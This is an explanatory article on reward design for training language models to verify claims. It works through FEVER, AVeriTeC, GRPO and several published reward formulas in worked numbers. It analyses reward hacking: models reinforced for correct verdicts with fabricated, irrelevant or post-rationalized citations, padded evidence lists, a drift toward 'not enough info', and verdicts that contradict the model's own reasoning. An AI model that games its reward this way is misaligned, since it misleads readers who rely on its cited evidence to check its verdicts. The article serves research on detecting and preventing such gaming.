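# Rewarding correct verdicts and cited evidence in AI claim verification

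## Claim verification and training by reward

Claim verification means deciding whether the available evidence supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open, and citing the evidence behind that decision. Journalists do this by hand and call it fact-checking. Language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, can also do it, and researchers now train them for it by reinforcement learning. The model tries to verify a claim several times, a formula scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The formula, called the reward, can give points for both the right verdict and the cited evidence. Depending on how it combines them, a model may score well with a correct verdict even when the evidence is missing, irrelevant, invented or never used.

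### The task and its labels

A model might have to check the claim "The author of *Frankenstein* died in London" against a collection of encyclopedia pages in which no single sentence is enough to verify it. Sentence Frankenstein-1, on the novel's page, names Mary Shelley as the author, and sentence Shelley-8, on Shelley's page, gives London as her place of death. A careful model searches for the novel, reads Frankenstein-1, identifies Shelley's place of death as the missing fact, searches again and reads Shelley-8. It returns the verdict SUPPORT and cites both sentences by their identifiers.

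*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the labels that such training still uses. Its annotators wrote 185,445 claims by altering Wikipedia sentences, then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info" (NEI). The claim "The author of *Frankenstein* died in Rome" would be refuted by one sentence that names Mary Shelley as the author and another that says she died in London, because a person can die in only one city. "The author of *Frankenstein* disliked London" would be NEI if no page mentions how she felt about the city. It can be hard to tell refuted claims from NEI ones. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as NEI even if they had a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships.

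The gold label is the label the annotators settled on, and the gold evidence is the sentences they recorded as justifying it. When choosing those sentences, they had to ask whether the selection alone, without their own knowledge of the world, gave them strong reason to believe the claim. Some claims, such as the *Frankenstein* claim, need several sentences as evidence, and some have more than one sufficient set. A citation counts as correct only if it includes every sentence in at least one of these sets. NEI claims have no gold evidence. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes the task as returning SUPPORTED or REFUTED with evidence, or NEI without any.

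Gold evidence is incomplete, as Thorne and colleagues acknowledge. Their annotators, who had a guideline of two to three minutes per claim, recorded about 72% of the usable sentences that expert annotators found in a slower search of all of Wikipedia. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one expert added 34 more sentences, most of them film listings. A citation outside the gold set may therefore be good evidence.

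The claims journalists check are messier than altered Wikipedia sentences. For *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 such claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, with evidence from the open web, and added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". It covers claims on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. To test whether the gold evidence was sufficient, they had a new annotator, who had not seen the original fact-check, reach a verdict from the recorded evidence alone. If the two verdicts still differed after a second round, they dropped the claim.

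A verifier may receive the evidence with the claim and only have to reason about it (offline verification), or it may receive the claim alone and have to search for evidence (online verification). Searching adds sources of error and makes the label "not enough information" (NEI) ambiguous. *FEVER*'s annotators used NEI when nothing in Wikipedia could decide the claim. A model that searches badly may also find nothing that decides it, and NEI would then accurately describe what the model retrieved but be wrong according to the gold label.

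### Policies, rollouts and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text given the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a claim, from the first search to the verdict. The policy's output is partly random, so two rollouts for the same claim can differ in their searches, conclusions and citations. The reward is a number given to each rollout, and training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write example searches or reasoning for the model to copy.

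A common way to make the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics and which He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, apply to claim verification. It samples a group of rollouts for one claim, computes the reward of each, and converts the rewards into "advantages":

advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

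The update then makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of the others less probable. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, GRPO caps how far a change in probability can count within one update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

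Suppose the policy produces four rollouts for the *Frankenstein* claim under an outcome-only reward, which gives 1 for the right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of evidence. One rollout takes the careful path described above. Another answers SUPPORT from memory and cites Frankenstein-3, a sentence about the novel's first publication in London in 1818. A third also answers SUPPORT but cites Shelley-94, which doesn't exist because the page on Shelley ends at sentence 60. The last finds the page on the novel but not the one on Shelley, and returns NEI. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The NEI rollout gets an advantage of about −1.73 and each SUPPORT rollout gets about +0.58, so training reinforces the rollout with the invented citation as strongly as the careful one.

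In the outcome-only reward setup that Shao and colleagues describe, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output gets the same advantage, so the made-up identifier becomes more probable along with the correct verdict. They also describe process supervision, which scores the end of each reasoning step and credits a token with the normalized scores of the steps that follow. This can separate good steps from bad ones, but it requires something that can judge a step.

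Since only differences within the group count, a claim on which all rollouts earn the same reward contributes no advantage. Once the policy always gets the *Frankenstein* verdict right, an outcome-only reward provides no further training signal on that claim, however bad the citations are. Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates advantages where the rollouts vary little in correctness, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If one rollout in eight gets the verdict right, its advantage is about 2.65; if four in eight do, each of the four gets 1. A lucky guess on a hard claim can thus be reinforced more strongly than sound work on a moderately hard one. Dropping the division removes this bias but gives less weight to rare successes, some of which are worth learning from.

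### Reward hacking

A policy hacks its reward when it scores well on the reward but does worse at what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what people want, from the proxy, which training uses. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order.

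Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the second robot. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though it still ignores the kitchen. Leaving things out of a reward becomes a problem when together they can outweigh something the reward counts.

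Suppose a verifier's proxy reward is the share of its verdicts that are correct, and its true reward is the share that are both correct and backed by sound evidence. One policy scores 70% on the proxy and 60% on the true reward, and another scores 80% and 40%. Moving from the first to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Hackability alone is a weak criticism, because Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that act at random, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost no practical reward meets either condition. The more important questions are how far soundness can fall as the proxy rises, and whether training actually causes this.

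### Three questions about a correct verdict

A model can reach the correct verdict but cite evidence that doesn't exist, that doesn't support the verdict, or that the model didn't use. In each failure below, the model gives the correct verdict, SUPPORT, on the *Frankenstein* claim.

| Evidence | Citation | Exists? | Supports the verdict? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Frankenstein-1, Shelley-8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
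| Fabricated | Shelley-94 | No | No | No |
| Irrelevant | Frankenstein-3 | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Incomplete | Shelley-8 | Yes | In part | Perhaps |
| Supportive but unused | Frankenstein-1, Shelley-8 | Yes | Yes | No |

In a closed collection, the easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the cited item exists, because a program can look up the identifier. Checking references to the published literature takes an open-ended search, which most training pipelines skip. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking to this problem. The proxy is an answer that looks sourced, the objective is an answer that is sourced, and the difference shows only when someone checks. In a borderline case, a model might cite Shelley-8 without having retrieved it, because it remembers how the collection numbers its sentences.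 The citation is not fabricated, since the sentence exists, but the model cannot have read it during the rollout.

Support is harder to judge, so most automatic scoring compares the cited evidence with the gold evidence. The result depends on how fine-grained the comparison is. *ProvenAI* (2026), a method for tracing the sources of generated answers, separately measures whether the answer is correct, whether the citations match the gold sources, and whether removing a source changes the answer. It matches citations by document title, so Frankenstein-3 would pass as a partial match because it comes from a page the claim needs. Incomplete evidence is hard to judge for a different reason. Many readers know who wrote *Frankenstein* and would find Shelley-8 sufficient on its own. It is incomplete only because the rules exclude background knowledge.

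Whether a model used a document depends on whether the document affected its output. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also among those the model retrieved and had a causal influence on the statement. Their example is a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have answered from what it learned in training and then looked for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same in both cases, just as the first and last rows of the table list the same citation. Telling the cases apart requires an intervention, such as changing Shelley-8 to say "Paris" and checking whether the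 verdict or the way the model reaches it changes.

Reading a citation more closely will not show whether it was chosen after the answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) point out in *Cited but Unused* that a citation chosen afterwards is picked to agree with the answer, so it passes a check for support.

### Why an unsound but correct verdict matters

People who rely on a verdict check it through its evidence. The code of principles that fact-checking organisations worldwide sign, reproduced on Full Fact's *International networks* page, includes the commitment "We want our readers to be able to verify our findings themselves." For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers, who all stressed linking to sources so that readers could repeat the check, and regarded the path to a verdict as no less important than the verdict. Fabricated or irrelevant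 citations make it impossible to repeat the check, and an incomplete citation leaves the reader to supply the missing step.

Whether unused evidence harms the reader is more debatable. A reader who opens Frankenstein-1 and Shelley-8 can confirm where Shelley died, whether or not the model used those passages. Abbas and colleagues' view that a passage which did not produce the claim lacks "confirmatory power" therefore seems too strong for such a reader. The fact-checkers disagreed about how closely an explanation must match how a tool actually works. Some would accept a clear explanation that did not match, while others feared that a tool might hallucinate an account of its own method. The harm is clearer for readers who do not open the sources or cannot easily judge them, as with the long legal and medical documents that Wallat and colleagues have in mind. These readers take a citation as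 a sign that the model consulted something. If the model adds citations just as readily to answers from memory, they are little help to these readers when its memory is wrong.

Training reinforces whatever behavior earns reward, which is a further reason to reward cited evidence as well as correct verdicts. In the training portion of *AVeriTeC*, 57% of the claims are labeled "refuted", so a policy that always answered REFUTE without reading anything would earn an outcome-only reward on more than half of them. Rewarding verdicts does indirectly reward the use of evidence on claims that the policy cannot settle by guessing or from memory. On other claims the policy has little incentive to read, and on all claims it has no incentive to cite the right passage, because a citation can be wrong without changing the verdict. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) notes that "citing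 the wrong passage is free" under training objectives that compare only the final answer with a reference.

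## How rewards score the verdict and the evidence

When part of the score depends on the cited evidence, a system loses points for a wrong citation. Researchers first built such scores to grade finished systems and later turned them into rewards for training. The rewards differ in what they compare the evidence with and in whether a correct verdict still earns points when the evidence is bad.

### Scores for finished systems

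The FEVER score, released with the dataset in 2018, is the share of claims a system gets right, where a SUPPORT or REFUTE verdict counts only if it matches the gold label and the cited sentences include at least one complete gold evidence set. A correct NEI verdict needs no evidence. On the *Frankenstein* claim, SUPPORT with Shelley-8 alone scores zero, the same as SUPPORT with no citation. Thorne and colleagues' best system labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when the label had to come with correct evidence.

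This rule doesn't penalize extra citations, so a system could cite everything it retrieved. For a public competition on the dataset, the organizers therefore counted only the first five sentences cited. A system can still add unnecessary citations when a claim needs only one or two sentences of evidence. But the rule also means that a system doesn't lose credit for citing sound evidence that is missing from the gold set.

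Matching identifiers works poorly on the open web, where two people can establish the same fact from different pages. *AVeriTeC* therefore records evidence as questions and answers, and its score measures how closely a system's questions and answers resemble the recorded ones. *From Verdict to Process* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a protocol that counts a prediction only if the verdict is correct and the evidence similarity exceeds 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In its tests, HerO, an existing fact-checking system, run with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, gave the correct verdict on 69.2% of claims, and 44.4% also passed the evidence test. HerO's average similarity was about 0.31, not far above the cutoff, so fairly small differences in wording may decide whether a correct verdict counts.

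Both scores are all-or-nothing for each claim, which suits grading but makes training harder. If a weak model makes eight attempts and each one misses some of the evidence, all eight score zero and the claim provides no training signal under GRPO. Training rewards usually split the score into parts so that an attempt can earn partial credit.

### A verdict that earns less without its evidence

He and colleagues posted Veri-R1 in October 2025 and published it in *Findings of the ACL* in July 2026. They train small models to search a fixed collection at most three times per claim, then return a label and a list of evidence identifiers. The reward has three terms and a weight on one of them:

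reward = format + (validity weight × label) + evidence

The format term is 1 if the output follows the required structure and 0 otherwise. It is included because a program has to find the label and the identifiers before it can score them. The label term is 2 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, which makes it the largest of the three terms. The evidence term is at most 1, so the maximum total is 4.

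The evidence term is the intersection over union of the cited and gold items, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For the *Frankenstein* claim, citing Frankenstein-1 and Shelley-8 gives 2 ÷ 2 = 1. Adding the irrelevant Frankenstein-3 gives 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. Citing only Shelley-8 gives 0.5, and citing only the nonexistent Shelley-94 gives 0. He and colleagues added this term to reward precise selection of evidence, and it does lower the score for irrelevant citations that the FEVER score would ignore. It also lowers the score for sound evidence outside the gold list, because the formula counts every item missing from that list as irrelevant. The term also requires a single gold list, whereas the FEVER score accepts any one of several sufficient sets.

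The validity weight scales the points for a correct verdict. It drops from 1 to 0.5 to 0 as the rollout cites less of the gold evidence. A rollout that cites all the gold evidence gets the full 2 points for a correct verdict, and one that cites none of it gets no points for the verdict. Surplus citations don't affect the weight, but they reduce the evidence term. The weight is meant to make the model learn from correct reasoning and not from shortcuts that happen to produce the right answer. But the formula can detect a shortcut only through the citations, so a model that guesses the verdict and then finds the gold passages gets the same reward as one that reasoned from them.

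This gate doesn't apply to the evidence term, so a rollout with a wrong verdict can still earn points for finding the right passages. This partial credit is sensible because a model that retrieves both *Frankenstein* sentences and then misreads one is closer to sound verification than a model that retrieves neither.

NEI claims are exempt from the gate, so for one of the three labels, a correct verdict keeps its 2 points whatever the rollout cites, even with no supporting evidence. The evaluation has a similar exemption, on the grounds that NEI claims often lack sufficient evidence or have subjective evidence annotations. In one of the odd cases in the raw data, the claim describes Honda Racing as an annual event that Honda organizes to publicize its projects, and the only recorded evidence is a sentence about a motorcycle called the Honda Winner. There is little point in training a model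 to cite that sentence, since it leaves the claim unverified.

The evidence term is also undefined when an NEI claim has no gold evidence and the rollout cites nothing. The intersection and union are then both empty, so the formula gives 0 ÷ 0 and the code has to set the value by convention. If it assigns 1, a correct NEI verdict with an empty list earns the full 4 points, and citing anything loses a point. If it assigns 0, the same answer earns 3 points, and the reward doesn't favor an empty list over an irrelevant one.

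### Rewards that simply add the terms

The plainest alternative leaves out the gate. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, use such a reward as the baseline for their TrustSwap study, which tests whether reliability labels attached to sources sway a model's verdicts. The model receives a claim together with its evidence. It returns a verdict, a confidence level, a decision on whether more searching is needed, the identifiers of the evidence it used and a one-sentence rationale. The baseline reward is

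reward = format + label + 0.5 × evidence

Su and colleagues call the last term an evidence-citation term but give no formula for it. It could measure overlap with gold evidence, as in Veri-R1, or something looser, such as whether the cited identifiers appear in the supplied evidence. They intended the baseline to be a controlled example of reinforcement learning for fact-checking, not to maximize accuracy, so it would be unfair to treat it as a considered proposal for rewarding evidence.

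The comparison is still useful. If the label and evidence terms both run from 0 to 1, perfect evidence adds half as much reward as a correct verdict, the same ratio as in Veri-R1. The difference in absolute size doesn't matter under GRPO, because doubling every reward in a group doubles both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation, leaving the advantages unchanged. The format term also has no effect once every rollout in a group is well formed, because adding the same number to every reward changes no advantage. Apart from the unknown details of the evidence term, the two designs differ only in the gate.

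Su and colleagues also tried a reward with additional terms. One of these, with a weight of 0.4, rewards a verdict that agrees with a natural language inference model, a separate program that predicts whether a text supports or contradicts a statement. This term links the verdict to the content of the evidence without requiring annotators to list the right citations. However, it doesn't check the citations, and its quality depends on the inference model.

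Yang and colleagues use a sum as well, but their system, ProFact, has to produce more than a verdict and a list of identifiers. It works in three stages. The model first breaks the claim into questions, such as "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and "Where did Mary Shelley die?" It then searches a store of web documents and writes an answer to each question, and finally it gives a verdict. The reward covers all three stages:

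reward = match of questions + match of questions with answers + verdict (1 or 0)

Both matches compare the model's text with the annotators' text by means of METEOR, a measure that researchers devised in 2005 for grading machine translations. METEOR pairs up words in the two texts if they are identical, share a stem or are synonyms. Precision, P, is the share of the generated words that have a partner, and recall, R, is the share of the gold words that do. In its original form the score is

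METEOR = [10PR ÷ (R + 9P)] × [1 − 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matched words)³]

The first factor combines precision and recall, with much more weight on recall. The second reduces the score by up to half if the matched words are scattered or in a different order. The reduction is smaller when the matched words form fewer chunks, which are unbroken runs of matched words in the same order in both texts.

If the gold question is "Where did Mary Shelley die?" and the model generates "In which city did Mary Shelley die?", four of the model's seven words match four of the five gold words in a single chunk, and the METEOR score is about 0.76. If the model instead generates "Where did Mary Shelley live?", four of the five words match on each side, and the score is about 0.79. The first question scores slightly lower than the second, even though only the first would settle the claim. Over many claims, good questions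 presumably share more words with the gold questions than bad ones do, but on any particular claim METEOR is a crude measure of meaning.

To score a whole list, the program computes METEOR between each generated question and each gold question. It then picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total and divides that total by the number of gold questions. Extra questions don't lower the score, and they can raise it by giving the program more to choose from. Yang and colleagues limit the verifier to five questions in evaluation, partly to keep overly long output from gaining an advantage. For the second match, the program joins each question to its answer and repeats the procedure, so the wording of the questions affects both scores.

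A correct verdict adds 1 to the reward and each of the two matches can add up to 1, for a maximum of 3. After training, ProFact's models average about 0.46 on questions and 0.30 on questions with answers, so in a typical rollout the two matches together add about three-quarters as much as a correct verdict. The answers are compared only with what annotators wrote, not with the documents the model retrieved, so an answer from memory scores the same as an identical answer taken from a page.

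These matches are only partly the feedback on separate stages that Yang and colleagues describe, because the method adds the three rewards into one total before it computes the advantage. Good questions therefore also help reinforce a badly supported answer in the same rollout. Process supervision could score the questions and the answer separately. Training and evaluation also credit verdicts differently. The AVeriTeC score gives no credit for a correct verdict unless the evidence clears the 0.25 cutoff, while ProFact's reward gives a correct verdict its full point however low the evidence scores.

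### Rewarding the amount of searching

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, train a verifier that searches the live web, opens pages and decides when to stop, with a limit of 30 tool calls. It ends with a verdict and a short rationale. No term in its reward looks at the content of the evidence:

reward = verdict (1 or 0) + (budget coefficient × tool reward) + format (0.05 or 0)

The tool reward is at most 0.15, so the maximum total reward is 1.20. Wang and colleagues added the tool reward because a reward for the verdict alone gives every rollout with the same answer the same score, even if the rollouts searched differently. They wanted to encourage efficient searching without teaching the model to stop too early.

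The coefficient is 0 for any rollout with three or fewer valid tool calls. For the others, the reference is the lowest number of calls among the group's correct rollouts that made more than three. A rollout at or below the reference gets a coefficient of 1, and the coefficient halves for every two calls above it. If no correct rollout made more than three calls, no rollout in the group gets the bonus.

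Suppose two rollouts reach the correct verdict, one with six calls and one with nine. The six-call rollout is the reference and gets the full bonus, while the nine-call rollout gets half. Under the published formula, a third rollout that makes five calls and returns the wrong verdict also gets the full bonus, since only the reference rollout has to be correct. This matters little next to the full point for a correct verdict, but it shows that the bonus is only loosely tied to good verification. The minimum number of calls is too, since four irrelevant searches are enough to meet it.

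OpenFC does control evidence in other ways. Its search tool removes undated pages and pages published after the claim, and it blocks professional fact-checking sites so that the model can't copy a verdict. Before reinforcement learning, the model also learns from 4,361 example rollouts. A different model produced these examples, and GPT-5.1 reviewed every step after the first and revised any reasoning that the evidence so far did not support. Wang and colleagues then kept only examples with the correct verdict. The reward used later in reinforcement learning has no term that would preserve the benefit of this review.

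OpenFC's reward may leave evidence out because useful pages on the open web often match nothing in any gold list. It is less clear why the reward doesn't use recorded evidence where it exists, as in *AVeriTeC*, one of OpenFC's training datasets, which supplies the same gold questions and answers that ProFact uses.

### Sums and gates

When a reward simply adds verdict and evidence scores, a correct verdict adds the same amount whether the evidence is perfect or invented. In Veri-R1, a correct verdict adds 2 × the validity weight, which is zero if the rollout cites none of the gold evidence and the claim isn't NEI. This gate can remove the reward for a correct verdict. Raising the evidence weight in a sum makes good citations earn more reward, but a correct verdict still scores higher than a wrong one with the same bad citations.

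The case against gating depends mostly on the quality of the gold evidence. An expert added 34 sentences to the evidence for the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor". If the gold set lacks them, a model that answers SUPPORT and cites only one of them gets a validity weight of 0 and an evidence term of 0. Its reward is 1, for format, the same as if it had answered REFUTE with that citation. Adding the verdict and evidence rewards instead would still have rewarded the correct verdict.

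Gates can also slow early learning. If none of the rollouts for a supported claim cites any gold evidence, Veri-R1's reward doesn't distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones, and a group of well-formed rollouts provides no training signal. Adding the verdict and evidence scores would still provide one. Arguably, a gate is supposed to remove that signal, because it would reinforce verdicts without the evidence to justify them. The intermediate weight of 0.5 is a compromise that lets a model earn part of the label reward before it learns to find all the gold evidence.

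Gating seems better for a closed collection where annotators have recorded most of the sufficient evidence. It is harder to justify on the open web, at least when METEOR is the test. When trained systems average a similarity of about 0.30, a strict cutoff would often withhold the label reward because sound evidence was worded differently from the annotators' evidence.

Neither approach checks whether the verdict follows from the evidence. If the model's reasoning were rewritten to contradict the verdict, all four rewards would give the same score as before, provided the verdict, the scored evidence, the number of tool calls and the format stayed the same. Rewards that assess the reasoning generally need a judge model to read it. The table compares the four rewards with the two older scores.

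| Score or reward | What it compares | Summed or gated? | Does it assess the reasoning text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER score | Verdict with gold label; cited sentences with complete gold sets | Gated, except for NEI | No |
| AVeriTeC score | Verdict with gold label; wording of questions and answers with gold wording | Gated, with a similarity cutoff of 0.25 | No |
| Veri-R1 | Verdict with gold label; cited items with gold items | Label gated by share of gold evidence cited, except for NEI; format and evidence added | No |
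| TrustSwap baseline | Verdict with gold label; citations by an unspecified formula | Summed, with evidence at half weight | No |
| ProFact | Verdict with gold label; questions and answers with gold text, by METEOR | Summed | No, only the wording of questions and answers |
| OpenFC | Verdict with gold label; number of tool calls with the lowest number in an eligible correct rollout | Summed, with conditions on the tool bonus | No, only whether the reasoning block is well formed |

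## What each formula pays for, worked through in numbers

The formulas fix how much reward each kind of attempt can get, so arithmetic can show where an unsound attempt outscores a sounder one. The calculations below apply the published formulas to invented attempts. They show what training encourages, but only experiments can show whether trained models behave that way.

### Seven attempts at one claim

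The *Frankenstein* claim has the gold label SUPPORT and two gold evidence items, Frankenstein-1 and Shelley-8. In Veri-R1, correct format earns 1 point, the right verdict earns 2, and the evidence earns up to 1. The gate scales only the verdict points. Every attempt in the table is well formed, so each earns the format point.

| Verdict | Evidence cited | Reward with gate | Reward without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
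| Right | Both gold items | 4 | 4 |
| Right | Both gold items and two irrelevant ones | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Right | One gold item | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Right | One gold item and a sound substitute for the other | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Right | No gold items | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong | Both gold items | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | No gold items | 1 | 1 |

Without the gate, a correct verdict with no evidence scores 3 points, while a wrong verdict with perfect evidence scores 2. With the gate, the wrong verdict scores higher. It is also more useful to someone checking the verdict, because the two cited sentences are enough to reveal the mistake.

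He et al. give half the verdict points when an attempt cites more than 50% of the gold items. An attempt that cites one of two gold items misses this threshold because it cites exactly 50%. Half credit is therefore possible only for claims with at least three gold items. With three, citing two and giving the right verdict earns 1 + 1 + 0.67 = 2.67.

The TrustSwap baseline would rank the seven attempts in the same order as the ungated column if its unspecified evidence term measures the same overlap. OpenFC's reward gives every correct verdict at least 1 point and every wrong one at most 0.20, regardless of the evidence.

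### Padding costs less than omission

With the gate, leaving out one of the two gold items lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while adding two irrelevant items lowers it by 0.5. Irrelevant citations lower only the evidence term, so they can never reduce the reward by a full point. In He and colleagues' setup, a rollout can search three times, and each search returns three entries. If both gold items were among the nine entries, a rollout that cited all nine would score 1 + 2 + 2/9, or about 3.22, which is more than twice the score for citing only one gold item.

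The gate is meant to discourage shortcuts, but it also increases the incentive to cite items that are probably irrelevant. Suppose a rollout has the right verdict and one gold item, and has found one more candidate. Citing the candidate raises the gated reward from 1.5 to 4 if it is the missing gold item and lowers it to 1.33 if it is irrelevant. Citing it therefore raises the average reward if it has more than a 1 in 16 chance of being the gold item. Without the gate, the reward goes from 3.5 to either 4 or 3.33, and the break-even chance is 1 in 4.

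This may still be the right priority, because a reader can skip an irrelevant source more easily than find a missing one. But long lists take time to check, and scores that don't penalize them tend to encourage them. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) lists the results of the first competition on the dataset. The teams in second and third place found more than 80% of the gold evidence, but fewer than a quarter of the sentences they cited were gold. Another team, Papelo, found only half of the evidence and came fourth, although 92% of its citations were gold. Differences in the verdicts also affected the ranking, so padding doesn't explain all of it. Veri-R1's evidence term does apply at least some penalty for each surplus item.

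### From rewards to advantages

GRPO reinforces a rollout only if its reward is above its group's mean, so the effect of a reward depends on the other rollouts in the group. Suppose a group for the *Frankenstein* claim contains four rollouts, each of a different kind.

| Rollout | Reward without gate | Advantage | Reward with gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, both gold items | 4 | +1.34 | 4 | +1.63 |
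| Right verdict, no gold items | 3 | +0.45 | 1 | −0.82 |
| Wrong verdict, both gold items | 2 | −0.45 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, no gold items | 1 | −1.34 | 1 | −0.82 |

These figures use Yang and colleagues' definition of the standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts. The other common convention divides by one fewer, which would shrink every advantage by about 13% without changing its sign.

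Training makes the unsupported verdict more probable without the gate and less probable with it. The gated reward discourages that verdict exactly as much as it discourages the rollout that got everything wrong. The gate also changes the third row, where the rollout found both gold items and then misread them. All the text in a rollout shares one advantage, so the ungated reward discourages the successful searches along with the misreading. The gated reward neither encourages nor discourages that rollout.

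The difference is larger when no rollout finds any evidence. If one rollout correctly guesses SUPPORT and the other three return wrong verdicts, the ungated rewards are 3, 1, 1 and 1. The guess gets an advantage of +1.73, which is larger than the fully sound rollout's advantage in the first group. The gated rewards are all 1, so the claim provides no signal.

The gated reward starts to provide a training signal once one rollout cites a gold item. If one of the three wrong rollouts cites Shelley-8, its gated reward rises to 1.5 while the others stay at 1. GRPO's scaling turns that half-point difference into an advantage of +1.73 for the rollout that cited Shelley-8 and −0.58 for the lucky guess. On a claim like this, removing the gate reverses both signs. The guess still gets about +1.68, and the rollout that found Shelley-8 gets −0.15.

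The ungated reward works better on easy claims. If all four rollouts reach the right verdict and only one cites the gold items, the rewards are 4, 3, 3 and 3. All four get the same verdict points, so the advantages depend only on the evidence term and are +1.73 for the rollout that cites the gold items and −0.58 for the others. The ungated reward reinforces an unsupported correct verdict only when the group's mean is below 3, which requires some wrong verdicts in the group. It therefore does most harm on claims where the policy is still often wrong.

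### The pull towards NEI

A correct NEI verdict keeps its 2 points whatever the rollout cites, and this exemption makes NEI attractive when evidence is hard to find. Consider a set of claims that look alike to the policy after it has searched. P(SUPPORT) and P(NEI) are the shares of these claims with each gold label, and c is the chance that a rollout cites all the gold evidence when the claim is in fact supported. Ignoring half credit, the expected verdict points are:

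answering SUPPORT: 2 × P(SUPPORT) × c

answering NEI: 2 × P(NEI)

The format point is the same either way. So is the evidence term, because it pays for the same citations under any verdict. NEI therefore earns more whenever

P(NEI) > P(SUPPORT) × c

Suppose 60% of the claims are supported, 30% are NEI and 10% are refuted, and the policy cites all the gold evidence for 40% of the supported ones. Always answering SUPPORT earns an average of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 points per claim. Always answering NEI earns 0.60, even though it is correct half as often. Without the gate, SUPPORT would earn 1.20 and NEI would still earn 0.60.

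Half credit reduces the incentive to answer NEI on claims with three or more gold items. If the policy also had a 20% chance of citing more than half of the gold evidence but not all of it, the expected reward for SUPPORT would be 2 × 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.60, the same as for NEI. When c is zero, NEI has the higher expected reward however rare it is.

GRPO compares rollouts for one claim at a time and rescales each group, so it doesn't follow this inequality exactly, but it still pulls the policy toward NEI. When no rollout on a supported claim earns credit for its verdict, SUPPORT and NEI score the same, so training doesn't discourage NEI. On an NEI claim, NEI rollouts get 2 points more than the others. If the policy can't tell the two kinds of claim apart, what it learns on NEI claims carries over to supported ones.

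The FEVER score has the same exemption. Thorne and colleagues point out that a system could score 33.33% in the competition by answering NEI every time, since a third of the test claims were NEI. Eight of the 23 teams scored lower, as did the organizers' baseline, at 27.45%.

The pull toward NEI may not be a fault. A verifier that can't find evidence should arguably say so, and a user may prefer NEI to an unsupported guess. But in the example, a policy that always maximized expected reward would mislabel every supported claim, including those for which it had both sentences, unless it could recognize when its evidence was complete. A policy that could do so would avoid this, because c would be close to 1 for those claims.

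### What both versions miss

A rollout that reaches SUPPORT from memory and only then looks up the gold items gets all 4 points, with or without the gate. It still has to find the right sentences, which an outcome-only reward doesn't require.

The reward can even be higher when a rollout's verdict contradicts its reasoning. Suppose two rollouts each cite both gold items but misread Shelley-8 as saying that Shelley died in Paris. One concludes that the claim is false and returns REFUTE, which earns 2 points. The other contradicts its reasoning by returning SUPPORT, which earns 4 points.

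Sound evidence that is missing from the gold list causes the opposite error. In the payoff table, the fourth attempt cites Frankenstein-1 and another sentence that places Shelley's death in London. Its evidence is as good as the first attempt's, yet the gated formula gives it 1.33, less than it would get without the second citation.

### How often gold evidence is incomplete

FEVER's annotators missed more than a quarter of the sentences that experts found, and these gaps affect scoring. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of their system's predictions that were scored as wrong because of the label or the evidence. In 210 cases, the system had retrieved evidence that the annotators had not recorded. The researchers recommend having people check such apparent errors.

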